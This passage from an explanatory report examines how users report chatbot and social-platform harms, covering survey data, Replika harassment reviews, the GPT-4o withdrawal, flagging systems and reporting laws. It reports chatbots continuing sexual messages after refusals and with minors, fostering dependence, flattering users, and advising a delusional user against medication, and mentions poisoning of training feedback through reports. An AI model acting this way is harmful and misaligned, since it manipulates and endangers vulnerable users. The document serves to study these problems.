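Telling an adult is also different from reporting the problem in the product. A parent may comfort the child or ban the app without contacting the company, and a child who tells no adult may still report the problem in the app. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 about harm from other people online. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), slightly more of those who had had an online sexual interaction reported the other person to the platform (53%)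 than told a friend, parent or other trusted adult (46%).

Chatbots may do worse, because many children don't know how to report a reply. Herbert and colleagues asked how many of the chatbots children had used let users report content.

| How many had a reporting option | Share of users |
|---|---|
| All of them | 11% |
| Most of them | 11% |
| Some of them | 10% |
| None of them | 16% |
| Not sure | 52% |

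Many of the children who answered "none" or "not sure" had used a chatbot with a reporting route. About nine in ten of the users had tried ChatGPT, where reporting starts with the thumbs-down button. A child who has seen that button every day may think of it as a way to grade homework help rather than to report something frightening.

Among children who had experienced a harmful or inappropriate interaction, 50% knew of a reporting option on at least one chatbot they had used, compared with 28% of other children. Some of that 50% may have learned about the option by looking for it afterwards. If the other half didn't know of any option, they could hardly have made a deliberate report, which would limit this group's report propensity to about 50% even if every child who knew of an option always used it.

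Users may voice more of their unease to the chatbot itself. Of the Australian children who had felt something negative because of a chatbot, 46% had told the chatbot at least some of the time, and 63% had told a person. Teenagers were less likely than children aged 10 to 12 to tell a person (59% against 73%). Young people also take other troubles to chatbots. According to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026), those who had had an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek a chatbot's help as those who had been bullied online. A company that searched its chat logs for complaints could therefore learn about some children who never find the report form.

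### Why people stay silent

Some people don't report harm because they don't recognise it. In the Common Sense Media census, 42% of children believed that AI can tell true statements from false ones, and another 23% didn't know. Children who said they knew a lot about AI did little better, with 37% answering correctly. A child who thinks the chatbot checks its facts has less reason to question a confident falsehood. Adults in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues made a similar mistake when they described a flattering chatbot as objective.

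Others recognise that something happened but think it too minor to mention. In Thorn's survey, 40% of the children who had sought no support after a potentially harmful online experience said it was not a big deal, and some of them may have been right. The figure is only a rough guide, because fewer than 100 children answered this question and they were describing other people's behaviour rather than a chatbot's.

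Shame is a more worrying reason for not speaking up because it grows with the seriousness of what happened. Among children who sought no support after an online sexual interaction, 45% told Thorn they felt embarrassed and worried about being judged, up from 17% in 2020. Another 22% felt at least partly to blame.

Users may feel shame about reporting a chatbot conversation, even though no other person took part in it, because staff may read the whole conversation. Herbert and colleagues found that 12% of child users had told a chatbot things about themselves that they hadn't told anyone else. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or still working out their sexuality, the share was 29%, compared with 10% of their straight peers. These teenagers were also more likely to have had a harmful or inappropriate interaction (31% against 16%).

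If those figures are right, the teenagers with the most harm to report would also reveal the most about themselves by reporting it. They would then resemble the invented group B, which suffered more harm and complained less. But the survey had only 86 sexually diverse users and didn't measure whether they reported less. The American survey described by Florida Atlantic University found more harm among heterosexual teenagers, which its researchers called counterintuitive. It also found that 13-year-olds were among the most exposed, whereas the Australian survey found little difference by age. A fixed correction for any of these groups would be premature.

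Fear of punishment may keep other children quiet. Thorn found that 19% of those who sought no support after a potentially harmful experience worried about losing permission to use the platform, and 23% worried about trouble with their family. Nearly half of the children surveyed had used an app or website before they were old enough, and for them, reporting a problem can mean admitting that they are underage. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi all told eSafety that they permanently banned or suspended the accounts of users they found to be under the minimum age. A 14-year-old who writes "I'm 14 and it keeps sending me sexual messages" could therefore lose the account. That may be right for the child's safety, but it gives the child a reason to leave out their age or say nothing.

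People also stop reporting when they expect no response. A 17-year-old girl told Thorn that she preferred blocking people because "sometimes nothing will be done" about a report. Most children (71%) said they would be more likely to report another user if a human employee evaluated the report, but only 39% said so if an AI program did. Anonymity appealed to more of them (79%).

This pessimism can be justified. According to eSafety, Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff at the end of September 2025. Nomi's seven employees shared the safety work. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 safety staff, and Character.AI had 37, of whom 16 were moderators. If users stop reporting because a company ignores their reports, the number of reports will fall just as it would if the chatbot had improved.

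### People in crisis

Distressed people who turn to a chatbot often keep it private. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21. NEJM Clinician reports that one in five had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 92% of those users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. According to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026), 63.3% had told no one about it, 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

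These people didn't tell others they were using a chatbot, but that doesn't mean they were hiding harm from it. Many may have wanted privacy. But the secrecy removes a safeguard, because a parent or doctor who doesn't know about the conversations can't notice bad advice or complain about it. The high approval doesn't replace that safeguard, since McBain and colleagues suggest it may reflect flattery rather than good advice.

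In the three months eSafety examined, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who wrote about self-harm to support. A user in crisis who received a dangerous reply would have had to recognise the danger, find a way to report it and explain it to a stranger. Some people drop out at each step, and a crisis probably makes each one harder.

### People attached to a chatbot

Someone who relies on a chatbot for companionship risks losing it by reporting a problem, because the operator might close the account or change the character's personality. In the Australian survey, 5% of child users said a chatbot had suggested it was the only one who really understood them, and 4% said it had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it. A user who believes either message is unlikely to report the chatbot.

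People can become attached to AI without being manipulated. Of the American children who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 25% told Common Sense Media that they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do, compared with 3% of those who had never done so.

The evidence that attachment reduces reporting is indirect, since these surveys don't compare how often attached and unattached users report the same message. The effect is plausible because some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew sadder about parting from a chatbot they had come to like less. Such users might have complaints but not want the company to act on them.

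### What Replika's reviews show

When the in-product signals fail, some people complain in public. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika on Google's app store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed the shortest and longest reviews and used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people checked the flagged reviews and confirmed 800.

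Many of the 800 reviews were too short to explain what had happened. The others described several patterns, and a review could describe more than one.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued after the user objected | 177 |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 |
| Sexual or romantic messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 |
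| Settings, votes or commands that failed to stop the behaviour | 85 |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 |

The first and fourth patterns matter most here because these users had already sent the discomfort signals a company would want. They had written "no" and "stop", downvoted replies, or set the chatbot to act as a friend or sibling. One reviewer chose the "brother" setting to avoid advances and received them anyway. Replika's own records could show such a user's downvotes, but in the review the user also reports having tried repeatedly without any change.

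The reviews don't show why the downvotes failed. Replika trained its model on feedback from all its users, so votes from people who enjoyed sexual conversations may have outweighed votes from those who didn't. The company also had a commercial reason to tolerate the behaviour if flirtation sold subscriptions, as the third pattern suggests. Replika could have tested the first explanation by checking whether a user's downvotes changed the replies that user later received.

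The share of Replika reviews that complained of harassment rose around September 2022, when the app's characters became able to send selfies. It peaked at 2.97% in December, when male characters began sending erotic selfies. Press coverage of the problem began just after the peak, so it probably didn't cause it. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. Someone tracking the reviews each month would have had a useful warning, even though few of them mentioned harassment.

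But the 800 reviews provide almost no evidence of how often harassment occurred. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. If one harassed user in 100 wrote a review that the study found, 80,000 users were harassed, less than 1% of the total. If only one in 10,000 did, 8 million were harassed, or 80%.

The count of complaints is incomplete. Annotators confirmed 77% of the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged, but they did not check the roughly 34,000 it passed over, except any in a test sample of 500. The recall is therefore much less certain than the precision. The length limit also excluded reviews of more than 68 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have been the most detailed. The data also omit people who stopped using Replika without writing anything.

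One advantage of app reviews is that users who fear losing an account can complain without going through Replika. Twenty-one of the 800 reviews came from people who said they were minors. Some reviewers described the chatbot continuing sexual role-play after they told it their age. A handful of credible reports of a problem this serious is enough to justify an investigation, whatever the rate.

### Forums and regulators

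Forum posts cover a wider range of products and problems. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots or model families, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the risks that users described into seven categories from a US government framework. Its labels matched the researchers' 87% of the time on a sample of 200.

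The most common complaint was that the chatbots were inaccurate or unreliable. Among other problems, safety and fairness came up more often in discussions of GPT, privacy in those of Gemini, and security in those of Claude.

These differences may come from the people posting as much as from the products. If programmers dominate the discussion of one chatbot, security problems will come up more often there, even if its rivals are no safer. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which tend to be posts that other Reddit users liked or wanted to argue about. A lonely person's account of a chatbot that replaced their friends might attract too little attention to be included. Even if it were included, the framework has no category for emotional dependence, so the model would have had to file it under something like safety. The study is a good source of problems to investigate, but a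 company shouldn't use it to rank chatbots.

Complaints to regulators are much rarer. WIRED reported in October 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT since its launch almost three years earlier. Many were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but several people attributed delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises to the chatbot. The total is tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it mostly reflects how few people think of writing to a federal agency about a chatbot.

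In one of these complaints, a mother in Utah said that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. Her son was unlikely to press thumbs-down on messages he believed, and his mother, who could see the harm, couldn't rate them because the conversation was in his account. Regulators and report forms that accept complaints from relatives can therefore catch some of the harm caused by messages that users welcome. This works only if someone else knows about the conversations, and most of the young people in the study by McBain and colleagues had kept theirs to themselves.

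The agency doesn't verify such complaints before recording them, and a worried parent may misunderstand what a chatbot wrote. OpenAI could check this one against the transcript if the son agreed. Even if he didn't, the complaint would still be a reason to search for similar conversations.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users who are attached to a chatbot can complain little about its faults but protest loudly when it is removed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested under the slogan "keep4o", and many wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

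Safety was part of the case for the change. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and some people had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had other motives too, since running fewer models is simpler and cheaper.

The protesters had reasonable arguments. Many were adults who said that GPT-4o had helped them write, cope with illness or get through lonely evenings. The model's higher average rate of flattery doesn't prove that it harmed any one of them. Losing a companion overnight can also be harmful, even to someone who would have been better off never becoming attached. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to a companion chatbot's behaviour distressed its users. Sam Altman conceded that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake.

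The protesters' wish to keep GPT-4o is good evidence that they valued it, but a user whose judgement the model had distorted would also want to keep it, so their wish is weak evidence that it was good for them. The campaign also couldn't represent people who had left after a bad experience or whose families had taken them to hospital.

The complaints about GPT-5 in August 2025 were sincere, but they reflected users' distress at losing GPT-4o rather than the effects of using either model. A company that judged harm by counting them would have concluded that GPT-5 was the more harmful of the two. Training a model to reduce such complaints would be riskier still, because the obvious way to do so is to make it more like the old one. OpenAI did make GPT-5 warmer in response to the feedback, but said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

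OpenAI could have learned more by first withdrawing GPT-4o from randomly chosen users, with notice, and asking both them and the users who kept it how they were doing a month or two later. If those who had lost the model were still worse off, the protesters would have had a stronger case. If they had recovered and were spending more time with other people, the distress would look more like the discomfort of giving up a habit. The trial by Zhao and colleagues can't settle the question, because its participants had volunteered for a temporary break and mostly used ChatGPT for productivity.

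## What social platforms learned from user flags

Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms let users flag, or report, content long before chatbots became popular. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) call flags a thin form of communication because they record an objection but leave little room to explain how serious it is. They also point out that a company can learn little from people who don't flag. Someone who watches an offensive video without reporting it may have approved of it, not known about the flag, or thought reporting was pointless. Surveys can help distinguish these groups, and Instagram ran one in 2021.

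### Bad experiences on Instagram

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users surveyed had a negative experience every week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience and about 100 would get the content taken down.

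The 51% appears to come from the 2021 survey. In slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) describes asking a random sample of users about five problems each, chosen at random from a list of 22. Of these users, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five problems in the previous week. The list included bullying, unwanted sexual advances and self-harm, as well as too many ads, app crashes and posts that too few people saw.

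The 51% is therefore not a rate of harm, and the 1% probably underestimates how often people report harm, since nobody flags a post because the app crashed. Bejar doesn't give separate figures for the serious problems, but even if people reported them ten times as often, nine out of ten would still go unreported.

Most users dealt with problems in other ways, most often by blocking or muting the account, and next most often by closing Instagram. Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*, which uses data from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, similarly reports that 47% of the children ignored harmful content or scrolled past it. Blocking a chatbot means giving up the chatbot, or at least that character, so leaving may be even more common among chatbot users.

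When asked about harm, Meta, which owns Instagram, usually cites prevalence, its measure of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Bejar objects that this covers only a small part of what distresses people. The gap exists partly because a problem that is rare among posts can still reach many users over time, as can one that is rare among chatbot conversations. The measures also cover different things. In Instagram's survey, 68.6% of unwanted sexual advances came through direct messages, which a review of public posts would miss.

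Surveys have errors too. Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised this to 13%, which is still about one in eight.

Instagram also surveyed a holdout group of users who hadn't received its recent wellbeing features. People with the features were less likely to have seen disturbing images that bothered them, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. Report counts could not have established these differences, because a new safety feature may also change how often people report. A chatbot company could run the same comparison before and after changing its model's behaviour.

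### How many reports platforms uphold

Estimates of how often platforms act on reports vary widely. The first two figures below come from Bejar, and the others come from the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17 Year Olds*, which again uses Ofcom's data.

| Reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Facebook, before 2015: reported problems that broke a rule | Well under 10% |
| Instagram, around 2021: reports that got the content removed | 2% |
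| UK children, spring 2025: reports followed by removal | 41% |
| UK children, late 2025: reports followed by removal | 27% |

These figures are too different to average. The children recalled what happened after they reported something harmful, while Facebook's figure covers all kinds of complaints.

Ofcom surveyed children before and after new UK duties to protect them took effect on 25 July 2025. Afterward, platforms more often told children they would look into a report (27%, up from 13%), and fewer reports had led to nothing so far (14%, down from 26%), but the share of reported content that was removed fell. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, sees this as better communication without better results. Alternatively, children may have begun to report milder content, which would lower the share removed even if platforms were as strict as before.

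A report that a platform rejects may still describe real distress. Bejar's team at Facebook found that in half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A photo of a party, for example, can hurt someone whose friends didn't invite them. In Instagram's survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. A holiday photo can have this effect without breaking any rule.

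Facebook's team asked teenagers what had happened, what they felt and how strongly, and used the answers to offer them help. Bejar says the best measure of success was whether the teenagers said they had got the help they needed. A chatbot company that counts only confirmed breaches of its terms will miss similar distress when no terms were broken.

Since February 2026, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms to publish figures in a common format on how they handle reports. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the figures cover notices from users and trusted flaggers, what the platform did and how long it took, by type of content, country and month. Anyone can use them to compare how often notices lead to action. Like eSafety's counts of confirmed reports, the figures leave out harm that nobody reported.

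Platforms also depend less on users than they used to. In 2014, according to Crawford and Gillespie, YouTube and Twitter reviewed content only after someone had flagged it. By the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports, automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content TikTok acted on, without human review. TikTok says that 97.6% of these decisions were correct. That figure measures precision and doesn't show how much violating content the systems missed. User reports are one way to find that content.

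### Who flags and why

Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged content, most of them from marginalised groups. Many flagged to protect other people, and two compared it to cleaning up a shared space. To protect themselves, participants tended to block accounts instead.

People became less willing to flag posts after platforms ignored their earlier reports. One interviewee had learned to "pick and choose" what to report. Another saw a post that accused a sexual assault victim of lying, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. If enough users think like this, platforms will receive fewer reports of harms their rules don't cover.

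The interviews also show that a company could easily mistake a flag for first-hand evidence or a like for approval. One man said he might flag a post for a friend without checking it. He also "liked" offensive posts because he thought this would help them spread, attract more flags and get reviewed faster.

Reporting can itself be a burden. Interviewees from marginalised groups said they saw more abuse, so they had more to report. A few had faced retaliation from people they flagged. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* found that harassed writers and journalists often felt that nobody was listening to their reports, and that the reporting tools could traumatise them further.

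### Coordinated flagging

Some people flag content to silence their opponents. Crawford and Gillespie describe Operation Smackdown, a campaign by bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim videos on YouTube. From 2007 until at least 2011, they published instructions for flagging videos as promoting terrorism, made playlists of targets, announced the day's video on Twitter and celebrated each removal.

In 2012, critics accused a conservative Facebook group called Truth4Time of organising flags against pro-gay groups. One of its administrators replied that the group had formed because gay rights activists were flagging its members' posts. A year later, after a British campaigner received a flood of rape threats, Twitter added a button for reporting individual tweets. Within weeks, white supremacists were using the button to shut down feminists' accounts.

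Mass-flagging campaigns can succeed if a company treats the number of flags as a measure of how bad a post is, or if its moderators are too rushed to check. But a company can't dismiss large numbers of flags, because an appalling post will also attract them.

A group that wanted to change a chatbot's answers on a political subject could use similar methods. Its task would be easier in one respect, because it could prompt the chatbot into giving a bad reply and then report it, whereas Operation Smackdown had to find videos to flag. If the company trains on the reports, the group could also change the replies everyone else gets, as a single hostile user did by poisoning a model's training feedback.

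### When reporting is hard

Companies can distort report counts too. Bejar says that platforms make it needlessly difficult to report unwanted contact and force users to misdescribe what happened to fit the platform's categories. In September 2023, he couldn't find a way for a minor to mark an Instagram conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. A difficult form reduces the number of reports even if its designers didn't intend that, and Bejar's testimony doesn't prove that Meta did.

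The design of a reporting form can greatly affect how many people complete it. When Facebook first offered 13- and 14-year-olds a series of questions about bullying, 11% completed it. The team then tested the wording with teenagers and offered more useful help, and completion rose to 82%, although there were more steps. If 1,000 teenagers started the form each week, the number of completed forms would rise from 110 to 820 with no change in bullying. If a company then undid the redesign, it could announce an 87% fall in completed forms, again with no change in bullying.

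A drop in reports can also be an improvement. When Facebook let teenagers say that someone was just being annoying, moderators had fewer reports to review and more time for serious ones.

To tell these cases apart, Bejar wants companies to publish how many people open the report form, how many give up at each step, how many submit a report and how many reports lead to action. These figures would show whether the form drives people away, but not whether the report button is hidden, because people who can't find the button never open the form. Bejar also proposes regular surveys of randomly chosen users, which would include those people.

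### Defences against bad reports

Platforms have several ways to limit the damage from false reports, but each can shut out honest users or take a lot of work. The simplest is to combine all reports about the same post into one case, so that a moderator reviews a post with 200 flags once instead of 200 times. But a post that upset 200 people may then get no more attention than one that upset a single person.

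A company can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate, as YouTube does. One simple formula is

weight = (u + k × a) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of reports a user has made, u is the number moderators upheld, and a is the average share upheld across all users. k sets how much history a user needs before their own record counts for more than the average. If a is 10% and k is 10, a newcomer has a weight of 0.10, a user with 45 of 50 reports upheld has 0.77, and a user with none of 10 upheld has 0.05.

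The company also has to decide how to combine the weights when several people report the same thing. The table shows two options.

| Case | Who reported it | Sum of weights | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless post that a campaign has targeted | 200 newcomers | 20 | 0.10 |
| A threat | One user with 45 of 50 reports upheld | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cruel messages that look harmless to outsiders | One user with none of 10 reports upheld | 0.05 | 0.05 |

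If the company adds up the weights, the campaign goes to the front of the queue. If it uses the highest weight, the threat comes first, but a post that horrified 200 first-time reporters would also score only 0.10.

The person receiving the cruel messages comes last either way. Their ten earlier reports may all have been sincere, but moderators rejected them because the messages broke no rule. This kind of weighting favours people who can predict moderators' decisions. It can discount reports from new and distressed users, including the teenagers whose worst experiences looked harmless to Bejar's team.

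From 2011, players of the online game League of Legends voted on reported behaviour and earned points for siding with the majority. Those who consistently disagreed could lose their vote. If most players don't recognise a certain kind of abuse, such a system gradually takes the vote away from those who do.

A company can reduce these problems by using the weights only to decide which reports to review first, and by reviewing a random sample of low-weight reports. Moderators will spend much of their time on that sample reviewing reports they reject. The DSA takes a narrower approach, requiring platforms to suspend the handling of reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, but only after a warning.

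Platforms prioritise reports from trusted flaggers because of their expertise. In the early version of YouTube's trusted flagger scheme, selected people and organisations could flag up to 20 videos at once, and London's Metropolitan Police used this to report what it considered extremist content. Under the DSA, national regulators award the status. Trusted flaggers are less likely than ordinary users to report someone as a prank or in a feud, but they have their own priorities, so a counter-terrorism unit won't be looking for the posts that trouble a 14-year-old.

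Staff can also review a random sample of posts, as they can with chatbot conversations, to find problems that users didn't flag. This takes time, and reviewers will still miss posts that are hurtful only to someone who knows the background.

Finally, appeals can correct wrong decisions. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions under the DSA, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so these percentages don't apply to moderation in general. But if a false report led to one of the reversed decisions, an accuracy score based on the original decision would have rewarded the user who filed the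 report.

People who report content can sometimes appeal too. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report*. But appeals take time, and someone who has had an upsetting experience may not want to argue about it again.

### Testing YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube also has buttons for people who only want to see less of something. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether they work. Its report, *Does This Button Work?*, uses data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, nothing. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected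 ones. Engadget reports the share of these unwanted recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 similar videos would still see 89 after pressing "Not interested". YouTube objected that the study didn't account for how its controls work. That is fair if the button is meant to reject one video rather than everything like it. But many users expected more, and people who think a button does nothing have little reason to keep pressing it.

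Bejar thinks companies should use this kind of feedback much more. In a Fortune (2023) interview, he suggested letting teenagers say "this content is not for me" and training the company's other systems on their answers. Using such feedback is less risky for a video feed than for a chatbot. If YouTube misinterprets a click, one person may miss some videos they would have enjoyed, whereas a chatbot company that trains its shared model on that click changes everyone's replies.

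A safer equivalent for a chatbot would be a control that affects only the person who uses it, such as one that stops a companion from flirting. Replika's downvotes and settings reportedly failed, but an experiment like Mozilla's could test whether such a control works by comparing the messages its users receive with those a control group receives.

### From public posts to private chats

A private chat has no bystanders who could report abuse. Suppose one in 1,000 people who see an abusive message reports it. If 10,000 people see the message in public, the platform can expect about ten reports. If a companion chatbot sends the same message to one user, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody reports it.

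Bystanders also have less reason than victims to feel ashamed, and they have no attachment to the speaker. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed often flagged to protect others, but a chatbot user may not realise that the same model could be sending similar messages to thousands of people. Companies could try telling users this when asking for reports.

Combining duplicate reports is harder with chatbots than with social posts, because a model rarely writes exactly the same reply twice. Staff would have to group similar conversations, and might merge different problems by mistake. But the benefit could be greater, because correcting a model can prevent the same kind of reply in many conversations, while removing a post deals only with that post.

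On a social platform, the company judges a dispute between two users, whereas a complaint about a chatbot concerns the company's own product. The company can act on weaker evidence in the chatbot case, because no author will lose an account or a chance to speak. But it also has more reason to reject the complaint, especially if the behaviour brings users back or sells subscriptions.

Platforms discovered millions of mistaken decisions because people appealed decisions about their posts. Nobody appeals on a chatbot's behalf, so if a false report leads a company to change its model, the company may never learn that the report was false unless its staff recheck a sample of the reports they upheld.

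Reporting a chat can expose the user's own intimate messages, so the closest parallel is private messaging rather than public posts. Zhang and colleagues cite research on encrypted messaging apps in which people's decisions about whether and how much to report depended on the risk to their privacy and their trust in the company and moderators.

A chatbot company could let users send only the offending message, remove personal details or choose a reason without attaching any text. This would probably bring in reports from people who now say nothing, but staff would have less context. Bejar's team often couldn't tell why something was upsetting even when they had the content.

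Trusted flaggers would also have to work differently with chatbots, because they can't browse other people's private chats. They would have to pose as users, as the campaigners who tested ChatGPT's report form did. These tests can show what a chatbot is capable of writing, but not how often real users receive it.

### Legal duties on reporting channels

Lawmakers designed the European reporting rules mainly for content that people share with each other, while the newer American chatbot laws focus on other safeguards. As of December 2026, none of the four laws below gives adults a general right to report a lawful chatbot reply that upset them.

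| Law | Must the company offer a report channel? | Must it publish counts of user reports? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for illegal content, if it counts as a hosting service | Yes, unless it is a small company |
| UK Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023 | Yes, if it is a search service or lets users share content with each other | Only if Ofcom places it in a special category and asks for them |
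| California's SB 243 | No | No |
| New York's AI companion law | No | No |

Under the DSA, a hosting service stores content its users supply, so the duty most clearly applies when someone shares a chatbot conversation through a public link. It is less clear whether the duty covers a reply that the company's own model generates in a private chat. Even established platforms have trouble with these rules. The accounting firm KPMG's comparison of DSA audits lists reporting channels and transparency reports among the recurring problems.

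The UK law requires services to provide a way to report illegal content and, on services that children are likely to use, content harmful to children. It can apply to chatbots that search the web or let users share characters, but its 2023 version does not cover chatbots that only hold private conversations.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reports that 16 American states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, after New York and California did so in 2025. Congress had passed none by then. Most of the state proposals require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, direct users in crisis to support and give minors extra protection. Many also require annual reports on safety and adverse incidents.

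Such annual reports don't necessarily include complaints. Starting in July 2027, for example, California's law will require companion chatbot operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users complained about a reply. JCOTS's list of common provisions includes neither a report button nor a count of complaints, though individual states may require them.

JCOTS recommended both as options for Virginia. Companies would have to provide a clear way to report harmful interactions and send the state an annual report on the complaints they received. After a year, the commission would assess how useful the data had been.
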